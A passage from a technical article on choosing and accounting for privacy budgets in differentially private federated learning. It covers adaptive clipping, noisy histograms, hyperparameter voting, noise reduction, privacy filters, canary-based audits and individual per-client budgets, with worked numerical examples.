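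The bits use part of the privacy budget. Counting each bit as +½ or −½ gives the server the same information as counting 1 or 0, but limits each client's contribution to ½, so the noise multiplier of the count is 2σ_b. For the whole round to have a noise multiplier of z, the updates need a slightly higher one:

z_Δ = (1/z² − 1/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2).

Andrew and colleagues recommend σ_b = m/20. With 100 clients and z = 1, σ_b is 5 and z_Δ is 1.005, so the updates need only 0.5% more noise. The error in b̃ stays below 0.1 about 95% of the time, and an error of that size changes the norm by at most 2%. The server needs only the sums of the bits and the clipped updates, so the method also works with secure aggregation.

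This recommendation does not work in small federations. With ten hospitals, σ_b would be 0.5, and at z = 1 the count alone would use the entire budget. If σ_b stayed at 5, the count would use little of the budget, but the noise in b̃ would have a standard deviation of 0.5. That noise alone would move the clipping norm by about 10% in a typical round.

The experiments tested clipping to the median against the best of five fixed norms, chosen with hindsight. Over 20 runs per task, the adaptive method did better on three tasks, about equally well on two and worse on one, which used questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. On that task the best fixed norm was 16, and the next one tried, 27.3, lowered the validation score from 55.1 to 51.8. In five of the six tasks, each client held one real person's data, so the method worked under natural skew. The researchers still had to search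 for a good server learning rate in every case.

Adaptive clipping gave Google mixed results on its keyboard models. The DP-FTRL algorithm correlates its noise across rounds, so the clipping norm must stay constant until the server restarts the noise. Xu and colleagues found that adaptive clipping worked no better than a fixed norm and sometimes slightly worse, and one German model trained with it made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They therefore ran adaptive clipping on small cohorts of 500 phones to estimate the norm and tune the server's learning rate, then fixed the norm for the final run with 6,500 phones per round. The best values were so similar across languages that tuning each model separately seemed unnecessary.

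A small cohort saves computation, but it doesn't make a probe more private. To keep the same noise in the average with a thirteenth of the phones, the server has to add a thirteenth of the noise to the sum, so each participating phone's data is less protected.

### Noisy histograms of labels and dataset sizes

A practitioner may also want to know which classes the clients hold or how many examples they have. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, describe a simple way to collect such information. The server fixes a set of buckets in advance. Each client counts how many of its data points fall in each bucket, adds random noise to every count, and sends the results to the server, which sums them. Heilmann and colleagues used this procedure to measure how much equally accurate models disagree about each data point, but it also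 works for counting diagnoses.

Suppose each patient has one diagnosis and the practitioner uses ε = 0.1 for the histogram. Adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε = 10 to every count gives the whole histogram ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, however many diagnoses it covers. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14, and its magnitude is below 30 about 95% of the time. Under replace-one adjacency, two counts can change, so the noise scale has to double to 20.

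The table shows what this noise means in several federations, with add-or-remove adjacency.

| Histogram at ε = 0.1 | What it protects | Noise in each count | Typical true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten diagnoses, one hospital with 1,000 patients | One patient | 14 | 100 |
| Ten diagnoses, ten such hospitals combined | One patient | 45 | 1,000 |
| Five size bands, ten hospitals | One hospital | 14 | 2 |
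| Five size bands, 100,000 phones, noise added once to the total | One phone | 14 | 20,000 |
| Five size bands, 100,000 phones, each adding its own noise | One phone | 4,500 | 20,000 |

In the single hospital, the noise shifts each diagnosis's share of the patients by about 1.4 percentage points. The noisy shares are still accurate enough to distinguish a hospital with an even mix of diagnoses from one that treats almost only tumours, and such extreme label skew does the most harm to the model's accuracy. They are not accurate enough to detect a diagnosis that only five patients share.

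If the total budget is ε = 2 and the practitioner adds the epsilons of the two parts, using 0.1 to learn about the data leaves 1.9 for training. The noise multiplier is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so training needs only about 5% more noise.

Client-level privacy requires a different histogram, because removing a hospital with 1,000 patients could change a single count by 1,000. In the last three rows, each client instead reports only which of five size bands it belongs to. The result is almost exact with 100,000 phones and noise added once, but useless with ten hospitals. If the hospitals only need to protect patients, however, each can report its number of records with noise of about 14, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands. Under replace-one adjacency, the number of records isn't protected, so a hospital can reveal it without using any budget.

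If a histogram has too many buckets, the noise can hide the pattern in the data. Heilmann and colleagues used 1,000 buckets at ε = 0.1, and the noisy results no longer showed that the scores barely varied. Most buckets were probably empty. If the software replaces negative counts with zero, as is common, each empty bucket gains about five false data points on average, so a thousand of them add about 5,000 per client. A practitioner who only needs to know whether the data is badly skewed should use a few wide buckets.

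### Letting the clients vote

A histogram describes the data but doesn't show which learning rate suits it. In *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025), the server publishes a list of candidate combinations of such settings, and the clients vote on them.

1. Each client trains a local model with every candidate, without noise, and ranks the candidates by accuracy.
2. It writes a 1 next to its k favourites and a 0 next to the others.
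3. It adds a small share of Gaussian noise to every entry.
4. Secure aggregation reveals only the noisy totals, and the server picks the candidate with the most votes.

Replacing one client's data can take at most k votes from some candidates and give at most k to others, so the vector of vote totals changes by at most √(2k) in Euclidean distance. The privacy loss therefore depends on k and the noise, but not on the number of candidates. A larger k needs more noise, but it helps when clients disagree, because a candidate that is many clients' second choice can still win.

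Liebenow and colleagues used k = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which gives the noise in each total a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes at ε = 1 and 103 votes at ε = 0.1. (The paper calls these values variances, but they fit its formula only as standard deviations.) If five of 100 candidates are good and every client votes for those five, their formula guarantees at least a 75% chance of a good choice with 50 clients at ε = 1, and over 99.99% with 100. At ε = 0.1, the noise mostly hides even a unanimous vote by 50 clients. The same happens with ten hospitals at ε = 1, because no candidate can get more than ten votes.

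The experiments used 100 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate decay and momentum. They divided handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or census records among 50 to 250 clients. When the data were divided evenly, the chosen settings came close to the best candidate and improved as the number of clients grew. On the census data, the vote sometimes favoured the second-best settings.

Skewed data spread the votes over more candidates. With 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, accuracy on the digits was only slightly lower than with milder skew. Accuracy on the photographs fell more, but even the best candidate did worse there. A vote based on local results can also miss settings that work well only when the clients train together.

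The main gap for a practitioner choosing ε is that Liebenow and colleagues trained the final models without privacy noise to isolate the effect of the vote. A learning rate that is best without noise may be too high with it. The practitioner also can't use the vote to choose the clipping norm or the number of rounds unless the local trials imitate private training. Every client has to train a model for each candidate, which took at most a couple of minutes in the simulations with small models. That is reasonable for a hospital but not for a phone.

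### Why private selection doesn't fit a federation

When one trusted organisation holds all the data, tuning can add surprisingly little privacy loss. In the method that Papernot and Steinke analyse, the organisation chooses the number of training runs at random. For each run, it picks a candidate setting at random and trains a model with differential privacy. It then releases the best model and keeps the others secret.

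The number of runs has to be random. If the organisation always does m runs with a budget of ε each, the total can reach mε, even though it releases only one model. If it draws the number of runs from a suitable distribution, the total is at most 2ε when δ = 0, however many runs it expects to make. An earlier method by Liu and Talwar gave 3ε.

For Gaussian noise, the total grows slowly with the expected number of runs. A training run with ρ = 0.1 has ε = 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Ten such runs come to ε = 8.4 by ordinary accounting. With private selection and an average of ten runs, Papernot and Steinke's formula gives about 3.7. The true leak may be smaller still. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) shows that the general limit is exact for some algorithms but not for DP-SGD. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues described private tuning as "in its infancy".

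The saving holds only if nobody sees the losing runs or knows how many there were. In a federation, the server sees each model and its score, and the clients receive a new model every round. Liebenow and colleagues conclude that private selection can't be applied directly in this setting. If the server is trusted, the smaller total could still hold against outsiders who see only the final model. The practitioner has to count every run toward the total for a guarantee against the other clients. DP-HYPE avoids the problem because its accounting assumes that the server sees all the noisy totals.

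Private tuning can also fail because the measurements are too noisy. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, studied noise from evaluating only some clients, from differences between clients and from privacy protection. Even small amounts of noise reduced the best tuning methods to the level of naive ones. They propose using public data similar to the clients' data to get a clearer signal.

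### Rehearsing on public data

Public data lets a practitioner try as many settings as time allows without using any of the privacy budget. Synthetic data does too, if the practitioner generates it from public knowledge, such as published disease rates. A generator trained on the clients' records would need its own privacy budget.

Andrew and colleagues give a recipe for client-level privacy:

1. With adaptive clipping, about 100 simulated clients per round and very little noise, search for good learning rates.
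2. Keep those learning rates and raise the noise multiplier until the model starts to get worse.
3. For the real training, multiply the cohort and the noise multiplier by the same factor until the accountant reaches the target ε.

The last step leaves the noise in the average unchanged, as when Google enlarged its cohorts for Gboard. McMahan and colleagues relied on this in 2017 to estimate the accuracy of models with large cohorts from models that had the same noise in the average. Google later tested the approach on its keyboard models. In more than three language tasks, training with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave similar final accuracy to training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, though the larger cohort did slightly better in some cases.

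A tutorial, TensorFlow's *Differential Privacy in TFF*, works through an example with 3,383 clients who hold handwritten digits. Each run lasts 100 rounds.

| Expected clients per round | Noise multiplier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 80.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 77.0% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 70.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 38.3% |
| 120 | 1.2 | 79.6% |

The tutorial treats a noise multiplier of 0.5 as the most the model can tolerate with 50 clients, which is a ratio of 0.01 to the number of clients. The accountant then finds the smallest cohort that meets the target of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with that ratio, which is 120 clients with a noise multiplier of 1.2. The resulting model is almost as accurate as the one trained without noise.

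The number of clients limits how much a larger cohort can lower ε. Even if all 3,383 clients took part in every round, with a noise multiplier of about 34, ε would be about 1.1. A smaller ε would require fewer rounds, more clients or a model that tolerates more noise. Ten hospitals that already take part in every round can't enlarge their cohort, so they can use the rehearsal only to check whether the target is realistic.

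The number of clients required depends heavily on how much noise the model tolerates. Andrew and colleagues calculated the cohorts needed for ε = 5 in a population of a million. A task that tolerated a noise multiplier of 0.1 with 100 clients needed a cohort of about 510, while one that tolerated only 0.01 needed about 14,000.

TensorFlow's example uses the same clients for its four trial runs and the final training, and one of the trial runs has no noise. If the data were private, the trial runs would also reveal information that the privacy guarantee doesn't count, because ε = 2 would cover only the final run. The example shows that enlarging the cohort works, but not that settings found on one dataset suit another.

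### What if the public data is different?

A poor choice of public data can reduce accuracy, but it can't weaken the privacy guarantee, which doesn't depend on what the clients' data looks like.

A practitioner who rehearses on evenly mixed data may plan too few rounds, because training takes more rounds when the clients' data is skewed. The privacy budget could then run out when the model is only partly trained.

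The simulation may also overstate how much noise the model tolerates, since noise does more harm when the clients' updates point in different directions. If the real model tolerates half as much noise as the simulated one, a phone company with enough phones can double its cohort to compensate. A hospital consortium with no more hospitals to add has to accept a larger ε or a worse model.

A fixed clipping norm may not transfer to a new task either, because typical update lengths vary so much. Adaptive clipping deals with this in large federations, but it needs testing too, as the failure of Google's German model shows. There is no private method for adjusting learning rates that uses as little of the privacy budget.

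None of these studies measures how much accuracy a practitioner loses by tuning on data that differs from the clients' data. Andrew and colleagues say that the public data should be similar enough to the clients' data, but a practitioner who can't see the clients' data can't check this directly. For keyboards, McMahan and colleagues point out that people type differently on their phones than they write in books. They were discussing which text to train on, but the same difference could mislead someone who uses the text only for tuning.

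With a noisy histogram at ε = 0.1, a group of hospitals can learn roughly how uneven their diagnoses are, and the practitioner can divide the public data among simulated clients in the same proportions. This reproduces label skew, and also quantity skew if the hospitals release noisy record counts. It does not reproduce differences between scanners or in how doctors record symptoms. The practitioner can repeat the simulation with more skew than the histogram shows and choose ε for the case in which the model tolerates less noise. That ε may be larger than necessary, but it reduces the risk of using up the budget on an unusable model.

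## Can epsilon be set or revised from what training shows?

Rehearsing on public data only forecasts how accurate the real model will be. If that model turns out less or more accurate than the application needs, the practitioner may want to change ε. But ε, like any other setting, can reveal something about the clients' data if it is chosen from results on that data.

### Starting from the accuracy

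An organisation often knows how accurate a model must be before it knows how much privacy it can offer. It can then look for the smallest ε that achieves that accuracy. De Fondeville calls this approach "utility-first" and recommends doing the calculation as if nobody had collected the data yet, the way medical researchers plan a trial. The calculation then reveals nothing about the data.

This works well for a simple statistic. In one of de Fondeville's examples, a test checks whether the average of numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds a fixed value, with Gaussian noise added to the average. The noise must not lower the test's chance of detecting a real difference by more than 1%. The smallest μ (one divided by the noise multiplier) that meets this requirement is 7.9 with 15 records, 0.28 with 100 and 0.048 with 500.

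No such formula predicts the accuracy of a neural network. Some theorems limit the error of private training, but they cover the worst case, so they suggest a far larger ε than most datasets need. Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017) found in *Accuracy First* that the theorem for private stochastic gradient descent gave no meaningful guarantee for their simple models with 100,000 records. The alternative is to train on the real data and measure the accuracy.

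### Why retraining adds up the budgets

The obvious way to search for ε is to train with a small value, test the model, and retrain with ε doubled until the model is good enough. Suppose a practitioner trains at ε = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the last model passes. The practitioner should not report 4, because all four models were trained on the clients' data and the server and clients have seen them all. By simple addition, the total is 7.5, plus the ε of any tests on private data.

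If ε doubles with each training run, the total for training stays below twice the last ε. But the last ε may be almost twice the smallest sufficient budget, so the search can use nearly four times that budget.

The penalty is smaller for Gaussian noise, because the squares of μ add up instead of the epsilons. Suppose ten hospitals take part in every round and train three times. The noise over each whole run is equivalent to a single release with a noise multiplier of 4 in the first run, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the runs have ε = 0.9, 2.0 and 4.4. These add up to 7.3, but exact accounting gives a total of 5.1. Smaller steps increase the penalty. If μ rises by 10% at each attempt instead of doubling, a long search can bring the total μ to 2.4 times the last run's μ.

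### Noise reduction

Ligett and colleagues keep failed attempts from adding to the total privacy loss by correlating the noise across attempts. Their method, called noise reduction, computes the best model once without noise, then prepares a series of copies with Laplace noise, one for each budget in a list ε₁ < ε₂ < … < ε_T.

1. Add Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε_T to every weight, where Δ is the most that one record can change the weights in total. This is the least noisy copy.
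2. Work backwards through the list. To make copy t from copy t + 1, leave it unchanged with probability (ε_t/ε_{t+1})², and otherwise add fresh Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε_t to each weight.
3. Release the noisiest copy and test it.
4. If it fails, release the next copy, and stop at the first one that passes.

Each copy on its own has exactly the noise that its ε requires. Anyone who holds copy t could produce all the noisier copies by adding random noise, without access to the data, so those copies reveal nothing more. Releasing the first t copies therefore uses ε_t of the privacy budget, not the sum of the epsilons.

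*Brownian Noise Reduction* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to Gaussian noise. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2025) shows that this extension is equivalent to averaging independent releases. Suppose the first release has noise with variance 4, and the practitioner wants variance 1. They can make a second release with variance 4/3 and average the two, weighting the second by 3/4 and the first by 1/4. Together the two releases reveal as much as a single release with variance 1. The first release uses some of the privacy budget, but all of that budget contributes to the accuracy of the average. Two separately trained neural networks can't generally be averaged in this way, which is why retraining wastes the earlier budgets.

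Testing the copies on private data also uses some of the budget. Ligett and colleagues add noise to the accuracy threshold and to each measurement, and announce only whether a copy has passed. The whole series of tests then has one fixed ε no matter how many copies fail, but a longer series makes the tests less reliable.

They compared noise reduction with doubling on a linear model that predicted the popularity of Twitter posts from 77 features. The table shows their average results, converted to ε.

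| Error allowed above the best possible | Noise reduction | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.075 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The tests used most of the budget for noise reduction, so Whitehouse and colleagues reduce the noise in the tests along with the noise in the model. Testing on private data then at most doubles the final ε, compared with testing on public data.

### What does a guarantee known only afterwards mean?

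Noise reduction gives an ex-post guarantee, meaning that its ε depends on the data and is reported at the end. Suppose the list of budgets is 1, 2, 4 and 8, the tests use public data, and the search stops at 2. With δ = 0, the results limit an attacker just as an ordinary ε of 2 would, but before the search the practitioner could have promised only an ε of 8.

The practitioner therefore still has to choose a maximum ε, and a security target is a sensible basis for it. As written, Ligett and colleagues' algorithm returns the model without noise if every noisy copy fails, and the reported ε is then infinite. A federation would have to change that step to return no model. Clients should also know that a harder task leads to a larger ε, so those with badly skewed data may get weaker protection than those whose data is easy to learn from.

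Ordinary differential privacy still holds after any further processing of the output, but Räisä and colleagues show that the ex-post guarantee Whitehouse and colleagues used may not. An attacker could merge several possible outputs into one and exceed the stated privacy limit. Räisä and colleagues analyse a definition based on Rényi divergence that avoids this problem and gives practically the same ε for Gaussian noise reduction.

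A noisy test can also accept a model that misses the target. Räisä and colleagues generated artificial census records and required a classifier trained on them to reach 82.5% accuracy on private validation data. Over 50 runs, the accepted classifier met the target about 60% of the time with one kind of test and 40% with another. Without noise, its accuracy was 82.9%, so the target left little room for error. A practitioner with a firm requirement should set the test's threshold somewhat above that requirement.

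### Does noise reduction work for federated training?

No one has made noise reduction work for training over many rounds. Whitehouse and colleagues say it applies only when the noise is added to a finished result. DP-SGD and DP-FedAvg add noise at every step, which changes the model clients use to compute their next updates. Removing the noise of round 1 later would mean recomputing every round after it.

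In federated training, "correlated noise" usually refers to methods that make a model more accurate at a given ε but don't let the practitioner choose ε afterwards. DP-FTRL, for example, makes later noise cancel part of the earlier noise. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (Gu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses public data to improve such cancellation.

A practitioner can instead continue training the same model until it is accurate enough. Räisä and colleagues did this with an image classifier, training only its last layer on 50 photographs from each of ten classes. The first stage used ε = 1.5. They then checked the accuracy every 50 or 100 passes over the data and trained further if it was too low. Each extra step increased the total ε, but built on the earlier training. The method reached the target accuracy with a low ε, although the reported values don't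 include the privacy loss from tuning the settings.

That experiment used centralized data, and no published study appears to have tried the procedure in a federation. Its rule for separate training and validation data would be useful there. As with clients set aside for tuning, the two sets don't have to share a budget, so the total ε is only the larger of the training and validation values. If the unit of privacy is the patient, ten hospitals could each set aside some patients for validation.

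Federations can already use noise reduction for one-off statistics, such as a histogram of diagnoses. The practitioner could request the histogram at ε = 0.05 and reduce the noise only if the result is unreadable. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) shows how to count such results and ordinary private computations towards one overall privacy limit.

### Privacy filters and odometers

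Ordinary privacy accounting assumes that the practitioner fixed the noise and the number of rounds in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for choosing them during training. A privacy filter stops the process before a step that would push the privacy loss above a fixed ceiling. A privacy odometer has no ceiling, but gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far.

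For simple addition, a filter adds up the epsilons of the steps and blocks any step that would take the sum over the ceiling. Rogers and colleagues showed that checking a running total in this way fails for the tighter rule, under which the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Their filter for that rule had somewhat worse constants than the rule itself, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later removed almost all of that difference.

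Gaussian noise needs no such correction. If every client takes part in every round, the filter adds up 1/z² for each round, where z is that round's noise multiplier, and compares the sum with its ceiling. Suppose ten hospitals agree on a ceiling of ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a sum of 1.73. After 60 rounds with z = 10, the sum has reached 0.6. The model has stopped improving, so the practitioner halves the noise. Each round now adds 0.04 instead of 0.01, so the remaining budget allows 28 more rounds. The hospitals keep their original guarantee, even though nobody planned the change in advance.

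The most accurate accountants can't always serve as filters. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the natural approach, which tracks the exact distribution of the privacy loss and stops at the ceiling. The privacy loss can still exceed the ceiling when the practitioner chooses later steps based on earlier results. Two possible next steps may both fit the budget, while one leaks more to an attacker who tolerates few false alarms and the other to an attacker who tolerates many. Choosing between them after seeing a result can leak more than either would alone. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows the same failure for trade-off curves.

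Regehr and colleagues prove that the overshoot is limited, with ε and δ growing by at most a factor that depends on powers of logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds, but this bound isn't precise enough for a promise to clients. A practitioner who samples clients and wants to adjust the noise during training should use a Rényi accountant, which gives a valid filter with no extra privacy loss. Practitioners who fix the whole schedule in advance can still use the tighter accountants.

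Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) warn in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* that measuring how much the released models have revealed, and stopping when that reaches the limit, can fail because the stopping time itself carries information. They prove that filters using the actual outputs can sometimes allow far more releases than filters that ignore them, but the former need careful design. For now, a federation is safer calculating its privacy loss from the noise it added.

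### Per-round budgets of 100 or more

Several federated methods adjust ε from round to round without a filter. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Differential Privacy Method Based on Federated Learning*, describe one called cosAFed. Each selected client starts with an ε between 100 and 200 for every round. The method then computes a score out of 100. It adds 30 points if the loss has not fallen, 40 if the accuracy is no better than its recent average, and up to 30 as training progresses. If the score exceeds 50, the client multiplies its ε by

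p = |1 − cos(A, B) · (M/N) · (Dᵢ/D)|,

provided that p is at most 1. Here cos(A, B) measures the similarity between the global model and the client's new model, M/N is the number of clients divided by the number selected, and Dᵢ/D is the client's share of the data. With 100 equal clients, three selected and two very similar models, p is about 0.67, so an ε of 100 falls to 67.

Wang and colleagues tested cosAFed on handwritten digits with 100 simulated clients, selecting three in each of 350 rounds.

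| Data | Method | Total ε reported | Average per client | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided equally | Fixed ε of 100 | 105,000 | 1,050 | 81.95% |
| Divided equally | cosAFed | 90,017 | 900 | 80.24% |
| Divided randomly | Fixed ε of 100 | 105,000 | 1,050 | 80.07% |
| Divided randomly | cosAFed | 88,372 | 884 | 79.93% |

The reported totals add up the budgets of different clients, which doesn't measure anyone's privacy loss. The fourth column divides them by 100 to give the average client's total under simple addition. With cosAFed, this average falls by about 16%, from 1,050 to 884, but neither value places a useful limit on what an attacker can learn. Even a single round at ε = 100 is too weak for that, and e^884 has 384 digits. The reduction therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that cosAFed protects data better. The added noise may still hinder real attacks,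 as it did for the DP-SGD model that Aerni and colleagues attacked at an ε above 10⁸, but Wang and colleagues ran no attacks.

Even these values are unproven. cosAFed does not clip the updates, so there is no limit on how much a client's data can change its update. Each client also sets its noise level from its own model before adding noise to it, so the level depends on private data in a way the proof ignores. A privacy filter would not allow this, because it lets later choices depend only on results that already contain noise.

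The thesis *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* reimplemented cosAFed and compared it with two Gaussian variants, only one of which clipped the updates. The clipped variant was the least accurate of the three. Some of the apparent accuracy of such methods may therefore come from omitting clipping, which the privacy guarantee requires.

Similar mistakes occur outside federated learning. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) varies the noise between batches, calculates ε from the largest noise level, and calls the result conservative. Less noise means a larger ε, so the conservative choice is the smallest level. The study also recalculates ε after training, counting only the passes up to the best version of the model. If training continued beyond that point, the later passes should be counted too,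 because they helped to show which version was best.

Varying the noise during training can still improve accuracy when the total ε is fixed. *Dyn-D²P* (2025) varies it in training without a central server. At a total ε of 0.3, its accuracy was 25% higher than with constant noise for one image classifier and 39% higher for another. The advantage shrank as ε grew, so adaptive schedules seem most useful when the budget is small, though a small budget also requires correct privacy accounting.

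### Auditing a trained model

A practitioner can also attack the trained model to measure how much it leaks. This usually involves planting artificial records or clients, called canaries, and testing whether the model shows signs of them. Older audits required training hundreds or thousands of models with and without a canary, which is impractical for a federation, but newer ones need only one training run.

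In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) toss a coin for each of many canary records to decide whether to include it in training. Afterward, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip doubtful cases. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the number of correct guesses is stochastically no larger than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, the audit gave a lower bound of 1.8.

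*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz et al., 2024) uses whole clients as canaries, each of which sends an update in a random direction. In a model with a million weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.001. The auditor therefore knows what distribution of cosines with the trained model to expect from canaries that took no part, without simulating any. Canaries that did take part align slightly better with the model. The auditor fits a normal distribution to their cosines and calculates ε from the difference between the two distributions.

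They tested this on a next-word model trained on Stack Overflow posts, with 1,000 canaries.

| Proven ε | Estimate from the models of all rounds | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The final model seems to leak far less than the proven ε allows, which agrees with Hayes and colleagues' reconstruction attacks. The middle column is more relevant to other clients, who see every round's model. The estimate of 382 is above the proven 300, but the method gives a best estimate rather than a firm lower limit, so this does not show that the proof is wrong.

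*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2024) gets tighter results from one-run audits by testing a whole trade-off curve instead of a single pair of ε and δ. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that canaries in the same run interfere with one another, which can hide part of the leak.

### Can an audit justify a larger epsilon?

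An audit gives a lower bound on the leak at a stated confidence level, while a proof gives an upper bound. If a model has a proven ε of 30 and an audit finds 0.6, the practitioner can't promise clients 0.6, because a better attack may find a larger leak. In NIST's test, for example, gene reconstruction became more accurate after an AI model and outside experts adapted the attack, although the trained models hadn't changed.

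The number of canaries also limits what an audit can find. Even if a model has no privacy protection and the auditor guesses correctly for all of 1,000 canaries, the one-run method proves only that ε is at least 5.8. Random canaries may also be harder to detect than a real client with very unusual data. A small federation, such as one of ten hospitals, can't add 1,000 artificial hospitals without ruining the model. It can add artificial patients instead, but this tests only the protection of single records.

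Audits are better at finding mistakes. If an audit's firm lower limit on ε is above the claimed ε, the proof, the code or the accounting must be wrong. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited published code with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was at least 2.79 (*Debugging Differential Privacy*, 2022). An audit could likewise catch a missing clipping step by having one canary client send an enormous update.

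Checking for such errors uses none of the clients' privacy budget if the auditor looks only at the canaries and at models that the guarantee already covers. But if the audit finds an error, the clients' data has already leaked more than they agreed to, and retraining with the correct noise can't undo that. The practitioner should therefore run the first audit during the rehearsal on public data.

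## Should every client have the same epsilon?

A single ε has to satisfy the client who wants the most protection. If a third of the clients want ε = 1 and the others would accept 2 or 3, the practitioner has to train at 1, which adds more noise than most clients need. Training at 2 would give the strictest third less protection than they want and still add more noise than the clients who would accept 3 need.

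Clients have good reasons to use different values of ε. A sexual-health clinic holds more sensitive records than an eye clinic, and a small hospital needs more noise than a large one for the same ε. People also want different amounts of privacy. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) uses figures from two earlier user studies. In one, 34% of people wanted strong protection, 43% medium and 23% weak. In the other, the shares were 54%, 37% and 9%.

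Individual differential privacy gives each client its own budget. For client i, the usual inequality must hold with ε_i for any two datasets that differ only in that client's data. If the budgets range from 1 to 3, the training satisfies ordinary differential privacy only at ε = 3, so a practitioner who publishes a single ε must publish the largest.

### Scaling the noise or changing the sampling

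Boenisch and colleagues describe two ways to honour individual budgets in DP-SGD, and both also work when the privacy guarantee covers whole clients. Noise scaling gives each client its own noise multiplier. Because the server adds noise only once, to the sum of the updates, it does this by clipping updates from clients with smaller budgets to a shorter length, which the same noise hides better. Client sampling keeps the clipping norm and the noise the same for everyone but includes clients with smaller budgets in fewer rounds.

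Suppose half the phones in a federation have phone A's privacy limit of ε = 1, and half have phone B's limit of ε = 3. The server samples 2% of the phones in each round, and giving every phone ε = 1 would require a noise multiplier of 6. The table uses the rough rule that ε is proportional to the sampling rate divided by the noise multiplier.

| | Common budget | Noise scaling | Client sampling |
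|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping norm for A and B | C and C | 0.5C and 1.5C | C and C |
| Sampling rate for A and B | 2% and 2% | 2% and 2% | 1% and 3% |
| Noise added to the sum | 6C | 3C | 3C |
| ε for A and B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Both methods halve the noise without weakening A's guarantee. They also give B up to three times as much influence on the model as A, through either longer or more frequent updates.

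In centralised training, sampling and noise scaling performed about equally well. Boenisch and colleagues gave 34% of the CIFAR-10 photographs a budget of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. Accuracy was 52.8% with a common budget of 1, 57.9% with sampling and 58.0% with noise scaling. Across ten comparisons on different tasks, each method did better in five. The gain over a common budget was sometimes less than one percentage point, as when they fine-tuned BERT.

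### Individual budgets in a federation

Lange, Borchardt and Rahm (2025), in *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling*, applied the sampling method to whole clients. The server calculates a sampling rate for each budget and then trains with adaptive clipping. They trained for 420 rounds with about 30 clients each, on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers and on CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 500 clients. The table shows the accuracy for different mixes of small, medium and large budgets.

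| Share of clients with small, medium and large budgets | Digits, by writer (ε = 1, 2, 3) | Photographs, evenly mixed (ε = 10, 20, 30) | Photographs, skewed (ε = 10, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small | 90.7% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| 54%, 37%, 9% | 93.5% | 41.9% | 25.4% |
| 34%, 43%, 23% | 94.6% | 44.6% | 26.5% |
| All large | 95.1% | 50.1% | 30.1% |
| No noise | 97.0% | 61.0% | 44.2% |

On the digits, individual budgets recovered most of the accuracy lost when every client had the strictest budget. They helped even more on the skewed photographs, but the model was still right only 26.5% of the time on ten classes, which makes it of little use. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the photograph models did no better than guessing.

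To compare sampling with noise scaling, Lange and colleagues used the privacy settings from an earlier federated study of noise scaling, in which 95% of the clients had ε = 0.6 and 5% had no protection. Sampling reached 90.8% on the digits, compared with 86.9% in the earlier study. They did not rerun the earlier method, so differences in the model or the training may explain part of the gap. The setting may also favour sampling, because the roughly 170 unprotected clients could fill a cohort of 30 several times over. Given the near tie in centralised training, this comparison is weak evidence that sampling is better. Sampling also requires clients to be available whenever the server selects them, and phones often aren't.

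### When other clients' choices change the risk

Another weakness of client sampling is that a person's risk can depend on the budgets other people choose, even if the person's own ε is correct (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026, *Your Privacy Depends on Others*). Suppose the share of strict phones in the example rises from 50% to 90%. To keep the cohort the same size, the server samples B at 5% instead of 3%, and raises the noise multiplier from 3 to 5. B's ε is still 3, but its trade-off curve can change, so some attacks may work better than before.

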